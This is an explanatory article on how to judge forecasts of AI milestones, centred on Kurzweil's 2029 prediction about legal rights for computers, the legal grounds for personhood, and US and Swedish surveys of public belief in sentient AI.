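# Public and Forum Predictions About AI Timelines: How to Judge Claims Such as "Legal Rights for Computers by 2029"

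## The 2029 prediction and what would make it true

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated milestone. The milestone may be technical, such as a program that can do a scientist's job, or social or legal, such as a statute that gives computers rights. Specialists have made both kinds of forecast since the field began, and poll respondents, internet forum users and bestselling writers now make them too.

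These groups arrive at their dates in different ways. Survey respondents answer because a polling firm or research team asked them, often about something they had not considered before. Their answers show what a population expects if the sample resembles that population. Forum users volunteer their answers, and this self-selection distorts the results. Forecasting platforms are websites, such as Metaculus and Manifold, that collect and combine forecasts. Their participants work from resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether a forecast came true, and can later see how well they did. Popular authors publish dates in books and interviews but seldom give odds. AI researchers know the technology firsthand, so they are better equipped to predict when a technical advance will happen than when a parliament will pass a law. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts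 on questions that have since closed, may know little about AI and rely on general forecasting skill.

The prediction that computers may have legal rights by 2029 combines a technical forecast with a legal one, and it is too vague to score. "Computers" might mean any machine or only the most advanced AI systems, and "legal rights" might mean a ban on cruelty or the right to vote. The biggest problem is the word "may", which allows for either outcome, so no event could prove the prediction wrong. A usable forecast would give a probability instead.

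Several terms also need a fixed meaning. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Surveys define it differently, so a predicted date for AGI means little without the definition the respondents were given. Sentience is the capacity for good and bad experiences, such as happiness and suffering. Subjective experience is broader and includes anything a being perceives or feels from its own point of view, pleasant or not. Legal status is a separate matter from all three. A legal person is an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties, such as a human being or a company, even though a company has no feelings. Legal protection is a rule against harming something, which doesn't have to be a legal person. Many countries, for example, make it an offence for a man to beat his dog but still treat the dog as his property.

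### What Kurzweil wrote

The date comes from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, which has a chapter each on 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, written in the present tense. His forecast for 2029 mentions legal rights twice, and both times he predicts growing discussion of them, not that computers will be granted them. The summary in the table of contents reads "There is growing discussion about the legal rights of computers". The chapter itself reads "Discussion of the legal rights of machines is growing", and Kurzweil adds that he mainly means machines that are independent of any human brain.

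The next sentence of the chapter is less clear. Kurzweil writes that something is "not yet fully recognized by law", but that the pervasive influence of machines on decisions at every level gives them "significant protection". He could mean that the law doesn't fully recognize the machines' rights or that it doesn't fully recognize their influence, and "not yet fully" allows for some recognition already. He is clearer about the source of the protection. People in his 2029 depend on machines too heavily to disengage from them, and that dependence protects the machines whether or not a statute does.

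In Kurzweil's chapter on 2019, people seriously discuss whether computers have subjective experience, but the rights of machines "have not yet entered mainstream debate". In his chapter on 2099, society has settled the basic rights of machine intelligence and argues instead over the many mixtures of human and machine. The law therefore changes at some point between 2029 and 2099, but he gives no year for it. He chose 2029 as one of four years for which to describe everything from eye implants to life expectancy, and did not calculate it as the date of the legal debate.

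Each of these chapters closes with a conversation between Kurzweil in 1999 and a woman living in the chapter's year. The 2029 conversation covers the law in more detail than the forecast itself. The woman's companion George, an AI, has invented a pattern-recognition method, but she holds the patent because George "needed a responsible agent". When Kurzweil remarks that George has no standing, she concedes that some limitations remain for those who cannot show a human origin. A "virtual magistrate" will hear a dispute over the patent, officially as the agent of a human judge. She also works with a census commission that cannot agree on who is a person. This is fiction, and Kurzweil jokes about his poetic license, but it leaves little doubt that in the 2029 he forecast, an AI system cannot hold a patent.

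A reader can easily mistake all this for a promise of rights. Someone who skims the table of contents finds "2029" above "the legal rights of computers" and may remember only those two items. The next line describes machines that claim to be conscious and a public that largely accepts the claim, from which a reader may easily infer that the machines would have rights. A second prediction with the same date adds to the confusion. The publisher of a later book by Kurzweil credits the 1999 volume and its 2005 successor, *The Singularity Is Near*, with the forecast that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. In Worth's *The Evolution Revolution*, Kurzweil traced the date to the 1999 book and added that an earlier one had given a range around it. That forecast is unqualified, with no mention of "discussion." Someone who half remembers both predictions can easily combine them into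 one about human-level machines with human-style rights.

Journalists have raised the same connection as a question. The interviewer in InformationWeek's *Ray Kurzweil* assumes that machines with human intellect, emotion and self-awareness will arrive "by mid-century, perhaps sooner", and asks whether they would have rights. The question is fair, but a reader who remembers it alongside the better-known year, 2029, will have linked rights to a date that the interviewer did not. Kurzweil's reputation makes such versions of the claim seem more credible. In 2010 he rated his own predictions 86 percent accurate, though *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that some independent estimates were much lower.

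### From computing power to a debate about rights

Kurzweil's reasoning starts from a plot of computing speed per $1,000 for 49 well-known twentieth-century calculating machines, published in *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008). Speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He attributes this acceleration to what he calls the Law of Accelerating Returns. Under this law, evolutionary processes, including technology, build on their own earlier results, which include better means of making further progress, so the intervals between major advances shrink.

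In the 1999 book, Kurzweil estimated that the human brain had about a million times the capacity of the most advanced computers. A million is about twenty doublings (2²⁰ ≈ 1,050,000), so at one doubling a year, computers would match the brain around 2020. Ten more doublings would multiply capacity by about a thousand, so $1,000 would buy the capacity of a thousand brains by 2029, at 20 million billion calculations per second for each brain. He allowed that the factor of a million might be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude, but a tenfold error would move the date by only about 3.3 years and a hundredfold error by about 6.6. A slowdown in the doubling could delay it much more. Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking around 2019 and relied on successors, such as stacked chips and nanotube circuits, to keep up the pace.

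Kurzweil acknowledged that processing power does not amount to intelligence. In Edge's *The Singularity* he called the software the more controversial half of his case, since without it "you just have an extremely fast calculator". He proposed copying the brain. Researchers would scan it, first in thin frozen slices and later from within using microscopic robots, work out how each region processes information, and rebuild those methods in artificial neural networks, which are programs loosely modelled on nerve cells. On that basis he wrote in Scientific American that people would have "largely mastered" the software of intelligence by 2029. His own chapter on that year is more guarded. In it, scientists have decoded many of the brain's specialized regions but fewer than half. Computers routinely pass apparently valid forms of the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a hidden partner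 and tries to tell whether it is a machine, but people still argue over whether machine intelligence equals human intelligence in all its diversity.

He argued that a machine that works like a brain will behave like a person, and so will say, convincingly, that it has feelings. He left open whether this would be true. "No objective test can absolutely determine consciousness", he wrote in Scientific American: an observer can measure behaviour and other correlates of experience but never the experience itself. He expected a dispute like the one over animal minds, which the machines would win. People will accept their claims for practical reasons, he wrote, because "they'll get mad if we don't". He gave a similar answer in March 1999 in The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*: "We'll settle it politically." He expected the machines to be cleverer than the people of his own day and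 to persuade the public.

Kurzweil predicts that by 2029 the public will largely accept the machines' claims and that discussion of their legal position will be growing, but he offers hardly any argument that the first would lead to the second. The link is plausible, since people who believe that something can suffer tend to ask what they owe it.

The later claims in the chain have weaker support. The claim about computing power rests on measured prices, and the claim about software rests on a research programme that was young in 1999. The claims about public acceptance and legal debate rest on a view of human psychology and politics, where nobody has a doubling time to extrapolate from. The order of events is also doubtful, because people attribute minds to machines long before the machines are capable. *From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman, 2026), a book chapter by a law professor in Singapore,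 describes Eliza, a 1960s program that played a therapist by turning users' statements back on them. Many users believed that Eliza understood them, even after someone had explained the trick. People could therefore believe that machines have feelings, and argue about their rights, decades before human-level AI arrives, though the law could just as well change decades after it.

### Four versions of the claim

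"Computers will have legal rights by 2029" could mean at least four things, some of which require far more to happen than others. The criteria below define each claim. An "AI system" is software that acts with some independence, with or without a robot body, and excludes a human with an implant. The event may take place in any UN member state, or in a state or province within one. For the claim about debate, a supranational parliament also qualifies. A judgment counts once nobody can appeal it.

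| Version | True if, by 31 December 2029 | Does not count | In Kurzweil's 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate: people publicly discuss rights for AI systems | A national or supranational parliament has debated or voted on a text about legal status for AI systems | Novels, petitions, forum threads | True |
| Protection: some law shields an AI system from abuse | A law in force, or a final judgment, forbids mistreating an AI system and binds the system's own owner | Rules against hacking or against damaging other people's property | Unclear: machines enjoy protection, but it comes from their influence |
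| Property: an AI system can own things or sue in its own name | A law in force, or a final judgment, lets an AI system hold title and bring a claim itself | A company that owns the assets while software takes the decisions | False: a woman holds the patent on her AI companion's invention |
| Equality: an AI system has rights like a human being's | A law in force, or a final judgment, gives an AI system the rights in the property version, a right not to be owned and a right not to be destroyed | Honorary citizenship; the constitutional rights of companies | False: the basic rights appear as settled only in the chapter on 2099 |

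The debate version is already true. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider a specific legal status for robots. The most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman describes this request and several proposals from scholars and law reform bodies. The resolution came almost thirteen years before the deadline, and two years before 2019, when Kurzweil expected machine rights to still be outside mainstream debate. A single resolution may not make a debate mainstream, and "growing" is harder to check than "discussion" because it requires a count over time, such as the number of parliamentary texts per year. But on any ordinary reading, what Kurzweil forecast has happened, and if he got the date wrong, he set it too late.

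This success shows only that people are debating rights for computers, not that computers will soon have them. Protection, property and equality each require a legislature to pass a law or a court to rule, and in practice, as Chesterman puts it, recognition as a person before the law "remains in the gift of the state".

The protection version would come true if a statute protected an AI system from its own owner, for the system's sake. Many existing laws punish a stranger who smashes a delivery robot because it is someone else's property, but an owner who smashes his own robot doesn't break them. Laws against animal cruelty, by contrast, apply even to a man who mistreats his own dog. A statute could protect an AI system in the same way and still leave it as property.

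The property version is easier to misjudge. Trading programs already make contracts routinely, under rules such as the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act in the United States. These contracts do not qualify. Chesterman explains that the law treats the program as an extension of its user, so its actions bind the user much as a slip of the pen binds the writer. A company set up to house an AI system does not qualify either, because the company is then the legal person. An AI system could still qualify if it acted through a human representative, just as a company sues in its own name but needs people to instruct its lawyers.

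The criteria for judging a prediction about legal rights need a rule for ceremonial grants of status. In 2017 Saudi Arabia conferred "citizenship" on Sophia, a humanoid robot from Hanson Robotics, and Tokyo gave online "residency" to a chatbot with the persona of a seven-year-old boy. Chesterman classes them as publicity stunts. Loose criteria would let such an announcement settle the question, and a forecaster who overlooked the looseness would lose for reasons unrelated to law. Requiring a right that a court would enforce against someone who ignored it would prevent this.

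The date also needs a precise definition, because "by 2029" can mean before the year begins or before it ends. As of October 2026, the first reading leaves about 27 months and the second about 39.

Some of the probabilities constrain one another. Equality, as the table defines it, includes everything in the property version, so it can't be more probable than property. Someone who gives 5 percent to equality and 2 percent to property has made a mistake. Either protection or property could be the more probable, because the law can grant one without the other, as it does for dogs (protection) and companies (property).

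In Kurzweil's imaginary census, the commission considers counting "virtual persons" of at least human level but gets stuck because such persons can merge or split into several. Any serious statute would also have to address this difficulty. For example, a law that let an AI system own a house would have to state which running copy of the program is the owner and what happens to the title when somebody makes a second copy. Companies avoid the problem because a register lists them individually. A register of AI systems might work too, but somebody would have to design it, which would take up some of the short time before 2029.

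### Two grounds for making something a legal person

States create legal persons on one of two grounds. Chesterman calls them instrumental and inherent; in plainer words they are convenience and moral worth.

The company is the standard example of legal personality granted for convenience. Medieval guilds and church bodies, and later the joint-stock companies of the seventeenth century, used it to outlive their members and to limit what each member stood to lose. None of this required anyone to believe that a guild could feel. Lawyers still disagree about whether a company is shorthand for a web of agreements among its members, a creation of the state, or a real entity with its own interests, but courts can decide cases without settling the question. Legal personality has also been extended for convenience well beyond groups of people, to temples in India and a river in New Zealand, which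 is why Chesterman sees little doubt that a state could extend it to AI systems if it wished.

The usual argument for making an AI system a legal person concerns blame. When a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, the fault may lie with the programmer, the operator, the manufacturer, or something the system learned by itself, and the victim's family may struggle to prove which. If the system were a legal person, the family could sue it. Chesterman finds this argument weak. A car that owns nothing cannot pay damages, and the manufacturer could avoid liability by blaming the car. The comparison with companies also fails, because a company's decisions can be traced to people who can be held responsible, while an AI system may be opaque even to its makers. He would rather strengthen existing law with duties of oversight, code that investigators can trace, and compulsory financial security against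 harm.

These are good reasons for a state to refuse, but they are weaker grounds for predicting that all 193 members of the United Nations will refuse, because governments also act for reasons other than wise policy, such as prestige. The objection that electronic persons would have no assets to pay damages could even lead a determined legislature to grant them more rights, since they would need to own property in order to pay.

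Human beings have rights because of their moral worth. A newborn has rights simply by being human, without passing a test or performing a useful function in commerce. In the past, the law recognized such rights in far fewer people. Roman law treated slaves as property, and the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that under English law husband and wife were one person, the husband. Advocates of machine rights rightly cite this history to show that the law can extend rights to more groups. The history also matters for predicting dates, because these changes took centuries and came through political struggle.

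The moral argument for AI personality is that if a machine reasons and converses just as a person does, it would be unjust to deny it a person's status. The reply is that a machine may imitate feelings without having them. Neil Richards and William Smart, whom Chesterman cites, use the term "android fallacy" for the temptation to credit any system that behaves socially with moral agency. Kurzweil admits that no objective test for consciousness exists, so neither side can show whether the machine has feelings. After considering both grounds, Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could give AI systems personality today, that none must, and that all should refrain for now.

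Convenience and moral worth support different versions of the 2029 claim. A legislature in any country could enact the property version for convenience if it saw a use for it, and the AI systems that already exist would be enough, sentient or not. Moral worth is the natural basis for equality and, usually, for protection, though a legislature might also forbid the abuse of lifelike robots out of concern for the people who watch. Kurzweil's reasoning rests entirely on moral worth, since he expects machines to profess feelings and the public to believe them. The European Parliament came to the subject through liability for damage, so the debate he forecast began for a reason he had not described. News that machines may be sentient should therefore raise the odds of protection and equality, but hardly those of property. Stronger evidence for property would be a government finding that it has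 no convenient defendant when an AI system causes damage.

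## Reading a timeline from a public survey

Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 the public would largely accept machines' claims to have feelings. Some of the best evidence on what people believe so far comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies the moral standing of AI, has surveyed US adults several times since 2021. In 2023 the median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive in five years, in 2028. Someone predicting legal rights for computers by 2029 could cite that figure and argue that rights would follow a year later. The figure's value as evidence depends on how the question was worded and which answers the researchers counted.

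### The samples and the questions

*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reports the first wave, of 1,232 adults in November and December 2021. A second report with the same title (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) covers the second wave, of 1,169 adults in April and May 2023. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) covers a one-off supplement, of 1,099 adults between May and July 2023. The project's main paper, *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), combines all three.

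The researchers recruited people through the polling company Ipsos and other online panels, then weighted the answers to match the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. With about 1,100 respondents, a result of 20 percent has a margin of sampling error of a little over two points either way. Weighting does not remove self-selection, because people who join survey panels may differ from other people in ways the census doesn't record, such as their interest in technology.

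The question about sentience began "If you had to guess" and asked "how many years from now do you think that robots/AIs will be sentient". Respondents typed a number, or a special code for "already" or "never". The researchers gave them the usual definition of sentience, the capacity for good and bad experiences. "Robots/AIs" covered intelligent entities built by humans, with or without a body, including virtual copies of human brains, which Kurzweil expected. That category is broader than the chatbots most people would picture.

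In the supplement, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis asked the same kind of question about the first AGI, the first human-level AI and the first artificial superintelligence. They left these terms undefined to learn how people responded to the words themselves.

The order of the questions may also affect the forecasts. In the main survey, the forecast questions came after sections on how humans should treat AI and how it fits into society. A respondent who has just considered whether it is wrong to torture a sentient robot may find such a robot easier to imagine.

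### From years to dates

Respondents counted from the day they answered, so the implied date is the time of the survey plus the median.

| Milestone | Median in 2023 | Implied date | As of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 2 years | May–July 2025 | Passed more than a year ago |
| Sentient AI | 5 years | April–May 2028 | About a year and a half away |
| Human-level AI | 5 years | May–July 2028 | Less than two years away |
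| Superintelligence | 5 years | May–July 2028 | Less than two years away |

Nobody can strictly score the AGI forecast, because the respondents had no definition of AGI, but there is some evidence that it was too early. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports that in April 2025, about a month before the public's date, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus was still 2031.

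The order of the milestones is also odd. AGI, as researchers commonly use the term, means nearly the same thing as human-level AI, yet the public expected it three years sooner. Many respondents had probably never come across the term and may have taken "general" to mean something modest. Superintelligence has the same date as human-level AI. People tend to answer in round numbers, so two sets of answers can differ somewhat and still have a median of five years.

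*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* gives the 2021 median for sentient AI as five years, but Pauketat and colleagues put it at ten in their 2023 report. They also write that expectations had shortened by three years, although the median they report fell from ten years to five. The three-year figure makes sense in calendar years, since ten years from 2021 is 2031 and five years from 2023 is 2028.

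If the 2021 median was five years, expectations did not shorten. The public's predicted date moved from late 2026 to spring 2028, which is about as much time as passed between the surveys. People who answer "five years" in every survey are predicting a later date each time, even though the headline stays the same.

A change in the answer codes also complicates the comparison. In 2021 respondents typed 0 for "never" and −1 for "already", and in 2023 the researchers swapped the two. Anyone who typed 0 in 2021 to mean "zero years from now" would have been counted as "never" and left out of the median, which would have made the 2021 date later. Even by their own figures, in which the median fell from ten years to five, Pauketat and colleagues found no statistically significant change between the two waves, so the median is an imprecise estimate.

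### What the answer options do to the median

*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* reports that in 2023, when respondents were asked how many years it would be until AI was sentient, 10.0 percent said it never would be and 20.0 percent said it already was. Another question was "Do you think it could ever be possible for robots/AIs to be sentient?", with the options yes, no and not sure. This time 23.8 percent said no and 38.0 percent were not sure, which leaves 38.2 percent for yes.

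These answers are hard to reconcile. If the same people answered both questions, at least 13.8 percent (23.8 − 10.0) said sentient AI was impossible and then gave a date for it or said it already existed. At least 51.8 percent (90.0 − 38.2) gave a date or said "already" without having said sentient AI was possible. The question invited a guess, and people can guess while unsure, so these answers don't necessarily show carelessness.

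The table uses an invented group of ten people to show how the options on a form affect the median. The middle column gives their answers when the form offers every option, and the proportions are close to those in the real survey. The last column gives their answers when the form accepts only a number or "never".

| Person | With "not sure" on the form | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Already | 0 |
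| Ben | Already | 0 |
| Cara | 10 years | 10 |
| Dev | 30 years | 30 |
| Ed | Not sure | 3 |
| Fay | Not sure | 4 |
| Gus | Not sure | 5 |
| Hana | Not sure | 20 |
| Ivo | Never | 50 |
| Jo | Never | Never |

An analyst who follows the AIMS method counts "already" as zero and leaves out Jo. The nine remaining answers, in order, are 0, 0, 3, 4, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50. The middle answer is 5, so the headline is "five years", even though Gus, who gave that answer, would have ticked "not sure" if he could.

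If the analyst puts Jo back at the far end of the line, there are ten answers and the median is 7.5 years, halfway between 5 and 10. If the form offers "not sure", only four of the ten name a date or say "already". That is fewer than half, so the group has no median year.

Leaving out "never" answers can also bring the headline date closer when a group becomes more sceptical. Suppose Cara, Hana and Dev, who answered 10, 20 and 30, all decide that sentient AI is impossible. The answers that still count are 0, 0, 3, 4, 5 and 50, so the median drops to 3.5 years.

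In the real survey, the median excluded only the 10 percent of respondents who answered "never", so the first correction is small. At least half of the other 90 percent, or 45 percent of all respondents, answered five years or less. Since 20 percent thought that sentient AI already existed, as few as 25 percent may have expected it to arrive within the next five years. "A quarter of US adults expect sentient AI by 2028, and a fifth think it is here" describes the same data as "Americans expect sentient AI in five years", but it gives a very different impression.

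The missing "not sure" option matters more, although there are reasons to leave it out. The option makes it easy for people to avoid thinking, and some who would choose it do lean one way. Without it, their answers show which way they lean but not how weakly. It is better to ask for a probability by a stated year, because an unsure person can answer 50 percent or 10 percent.

AIMS has a question of this kind, with a horizon of 100 years. The Sentience Institute reports that the average answer in 2021 was 60 percent. One person could not easily give even odds of sentient AI within ten years and only 60 percent within a hundred, because that would leave just ten points for the other ninety years. A survey can still produce both results, because the average includes the sceptics' low probabilities, while the median omits anyone who answered "never". In their report on that wave, Pauketat and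 colleagues warned that the form of the question had affected the answers about whether and when AI would become sentient.

### A Swedish survey in which most people said no

Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults to take part in a survey between June and October 2024, first online and then on paper. They received 1,026 answers, a response rate of 25.4 percent. They first asked whether AI would lead to each of six developments. Only people who answered yes for a development then chose a period for it, from "less than 1 year" to "more than 20 years".

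One development was computers or robots that could perform all types of jobs as well as humans.

| Expected arrival | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 0.7% |
| 1–5 years | 4.1% |
| 6–10 years | 8.3% |
| 11–15 years | 6.7% |
| 16–20 years | 3.1% |
| More than 20 years | 5.4% |
| Never | 71.6% |

Fors Connolly and colleagues write that 12 percent expected this within ten years. The figures in their table add up to 13.1 percent, and the 12 percent seems to leave out the few people who chose "less than one year." For 2029, the first two rows matter most. Only 4.8 percent expected such machines within five years, or by the second half of 2029.

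The Swedish study included "never" in its percentages, treating it as a legitimate view of the future rather than a missing answer. The median Swede therefore expects that such a machine will never exist. If the study had dropped "never", as the AIMS researchers did, the median would fall in the 11-to-15-year band, and a newspaper could truthfully have reported that Swedes who expect AI to do every job expect it in the late 2030s.

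That choice does not explain why the two countries differ so much, because 71.6 percent said "never" in Sweden and only 10.0 percent did in the American survey. One likely reason is the milestone, since "all types of jobs" includes plumbing and nursing. An AI could outdo people at every desk job and still not reach it. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that AI researchers also give much later dates when asked about occupations instead of tasks.

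The two surveys also asked the question in different forms. In Sweden, "will not" was one of two equal options at the start. In the American survey, a sceptic had to remember to type −1 in a box meant for years. Neither form let people say they were unsure, so undecided Swedes may have ticked "will not", while undecided Americans had to come up with a number and may have given an early date. If so, the Swedish figures overstate how many people rule the technology out, and the American figures overstate how many expect it soon.

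The Swedes did not dismiss AI in general. 82.6 percent expected it to bring major medical breakthroughs, most of them within ten years. More of them expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9 percent) than machines able to do all jobs (28.4 percent). Some evidently think a machine could overpower humanity without being able to do every job, or else they answered each question without comparing the two.

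The summary of the Swedish paper also needs checking against the table. The abstract says that people projected AGI, its term for the question about jobs, to be more than 20 years away. But only 5.4 percent chose "more than 20 years", less than half the share who expected it within ten. The abstract's description fits the public's answers only if it also includes the large majority who said it would never happen.

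### How opinion stood at the end of 2024

*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports results from the third AIMS wave, conducted in November and December 2024. Of 1,099 US adults, 17 percent believed that sentient AI already existed, 45 percent believed that it did not, and 38 percent were not sure. In 2021, 18 percent believed that it existed. ChatGPT came out between those two waves, but the difference is well within sampling error.

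Answers to the question of whether AI could ever be sentient have also barely moved.

| Could AI ever be sentient? | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 35% | 38% | 35% |
| No | 24% | 24% | 25% |
| Not sure | 42% | 38% | 40% |

Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 would require a much faster change than these three waves show. The newest answers are almost two years old, though, and AI has advanced a great deal since, so a wave from 2026 could look different.

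In the 2024 study, the researchers also tested how much the source of a sample matters by giving the same survey to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. They used its option for a representative sample. The Prolific and Ipsos samples differed significantly on 82 percent of the questions. On Prolific, 64 percent had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29 percent in the Ipsos sample, and only 11 percent believed that sentient AI existed, compared with 17 percent.

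Education, politics and experience with AI explained little of the gap in people's attitudes, so adjusting for them would probably do little to correct for such differences. "Representative" means only that a sample matches the population on chosen traits, which on Prolific were age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation.

### Support for legal rights

AIMS contains a question about legal rights, and its results are easy to mistake for a forecast. Respondents in the supplement said how far they agreed with the statement "I support granting legal rights to robots/AIs". The main survey had a version about sentient AI. In 2023, 37.7 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI and 26.8 percent for AI in general, as reported in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*

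These are percentages of people who had an opinion, and they include those who only "somewhat" agreed. The share of all adults is smaller. If one respondent in five had no opinion, 37.7 percent of those with an opinion would be about 30 percent of the whole sample.

The 10.9-point gap between the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of the word "sentient", either. The version about sentient AI appeared in a survey about morality and the other in a survey about risk and safety, with different respondents. People who have just answered questions about human extinction may be less willing to grant rights.

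The statement contains no date and measures what people want rather than what they expect, so support for it is not a forecast. A respondent can favour rights for sentient AI while believing that no AI will ever be sentient, or oppose them while expecting Congress to grant them anyway. The statement also doesn't specify which rights.

Opinion varies with what the law would do. In the 2023 supplement, a majority agreed that torturing AI was wrong, and about half agreed that people must respect the personhood of a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) if it developed the capacity to suffer. Both figures are higher than support for legal rights for AI in general. A narrow law against abuse would probably start with more public sympathy than a general grant of rights, but people can express sympathy in a survey without doing anything to get a bill introduced.

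Support for a global ban on developing sentient AI was 58 percent in 2021, 62 percent in 2023 and 66 percent in 2024. A person can consistently support both the ban and legal rights, believing that nobody should create a sentient AI but that anyone who does should treat it decently. The ban matters to forecasters because, if it worked, it would remove the main moral reason for granting rights.

Before the 2021 survey, the researchers registered a prediction for each question so that they could not adjust it afterwards. Each prediction was an 80 percent credible interval, meaning a range that should contain the true figure eight times out of ten. They forecast 24.4 percent support for the ban, but the actual figure was 57.7 percent.

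According to the Sentience Institute, 53 of 77 survey results (69 percent) fell inside the range researchers had predicted; with good calibration, about 62 would have. The researchers guessed too low on 18 questions and too high on 6. Even people who study this subject professionally were too sure of what the public thought, so someone who dismisses a law because "voters would never accept it" or predicts one because "voters will demand it" should expect to do no better without data.

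### A checklist for reading a survey

- Add the median to the year in which people answered. Counting five years from the publication of the main AIMS paper in 2024, instead of from 2023, would give the wrong date.
- Read the question itself and any definition that came with it.
- Find out whether people could answer "never", "already" and "not sure", and what the researchers did with those answers.
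- Work out what share of all respondents expects the event by the year you care about. For 2029 this is more useful than any median.
- Check whether a percentage leaves out people with no opinion.
- Ask how people came to be in the sample, and how many of those invited did not reply.
- Compare the summary with the tables.
- Keep what people want apart from what they expect to happen.

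## What leads people to expect machine minds soon

A survey can show that people expect sentient AI within five years without showing why. The reason matters because a date based on an engineering trend deserves more trust than one based on a touching conversation with a chatbot. Researchers have studied several possible influences: what machines can do, how human they seem, news and stories about them, and the rights that other nonhumans already hold. A few studies went beyond correlation, but they measured beliefs and attitudes, not the dates people expect.

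### From ability to feeling

Many people believe that doing certain jobs well requires feelings. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They showed about half of each group thirteen tasks and asked which ones an AI system would need subjective experience to do at least as well as a skilled human. The table shows the share who said subjective experience was necessary for each of ten of those tasks.

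| Task | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Serve as a therapist | 68% | 43% |
| Act as a fair judge | 61% | 33% |
| Write a complex book | 56% | 34% |
| Make a film that resonates with people | 51% | 30% |
| Compose evocative music | 46% | 27% |
| Teach | 38% | 23% |
| Develop a scientific theory | 31% | 25% |
| Chat convincingly online | 31% | 21% |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 26% | 16% |
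| Accumulate vast wealth | 20% | 10% |

Most of the public thought the first four tasks required subjective experience. There was no task that most researchers thought required it. The public was also twice as likely to think experience was needed to write a complex book as to write a bestseller. People seem to link feeling to work that depends on understanding other people. Difficulty doesn't explain the public's answers, since producing a new scientific theory is harder than conducting most therapy sessions.

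This belief can bring forward the date at which someone expects machines to feel. Someone who thinks only a feeling being can be a good therapist, and then meets a program that is good at therapy, must drop the belief, deny that the program is good, or conclude that it feels. Anyone who would conclude that it feels must expect feeling machines no later than good AI therapists. Each time AI gains such an ability sooner than they expected, their date for machine feeling moves closer too.

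Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose Ann and Bob each give a 10 percent chance that a certain program has subjective experience. Both think a program with experience would have a 50 percent chance of being a good therapist. For a program without experience, Ann puts that chance at only 5 percent, while Bob keeps it at 50 percent. Trials then show that the program is a good therapist. Ann's probability that it has experience should rise to 0.10 × 0.50 / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05), or about 53 percent, while Bob's should stay at 10 percent. Both have reasoned correctly, but they disagree about what a machine can do without feeling anything, so a reader judging Ann's forecast needs to know why she chose 5 percent.

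The same belief can also make a forecast too late. Someone who is sure that therapists must have feelings, and that machines won't have them for a century, will expect no good AI therapist until then.

There is also evidence that people often don't infer feeling from ability. By May 2024 chatbots could hold a convincing conversation, yet only 31 percent of the public thought this required subjective experience. Perhaps people never thought it did, or perhaps they changed their minds once machines could converse. If they changed their minds, the share who think being a therapist requires experience, now 68 percent, may also fall as AI therapy becomes familiar. Dreksler and colleagues also found no significant difference between the median forecasts of the public and the researchers, though the public linked many more abilities to experience.

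In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) found that people readily credit a machine with intelligence but not feeling. In July and August 2024, they asked 410 US adults to rate, from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of each of twenty mental states. The average rating was 59 for states related to intelligence, such as memory and planning, and 12 for states related to experience, such as happiness and fear.

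### Human-like cues and frequent use

People seem to judge whether a chatbot is conscious more by its manner than by its knowledge. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which self-reflection and emotional expression contributed more to perceived consciousness than apparent knowledge did. The same cue could make one respondent see more consciousness and another less. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* lists cues that raise the impression of experience, including an emotional tone, references to a personal past, and phrases such as "I might be wrong".

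A company can add these cues without making its system any more capable. In *Behaviourism's Revenge* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Henry Shevlin calls this kind of design "anthropomimesis" and distinguishes it from anthropomorphism, the human habit of seeing minds in other things. He argues that ChatGPT became a mass-market product mainly because OpenAI changed the interface and trained the model to answer helpfully in a consistent persona, while the underlying capabilities changed little. If he is right, machines can start to seem much more like minds in a year of modest technical progress. A forecaster who mistakes that change for rapid progress in capability will predict dates that are too early.

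In the best-known study of how ChatGPT use relates to belief in its consciousness, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 people in the United States in July 2023. According to the University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, two-thirds thought ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness, and people who used it more were more likely to think so. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, a preprint about a survey of 1,736 people in Poland, puts the share at 74 percent. Older and better-educated respondents were slightly more sceptical, and right-leaning respondents were slightly less so.

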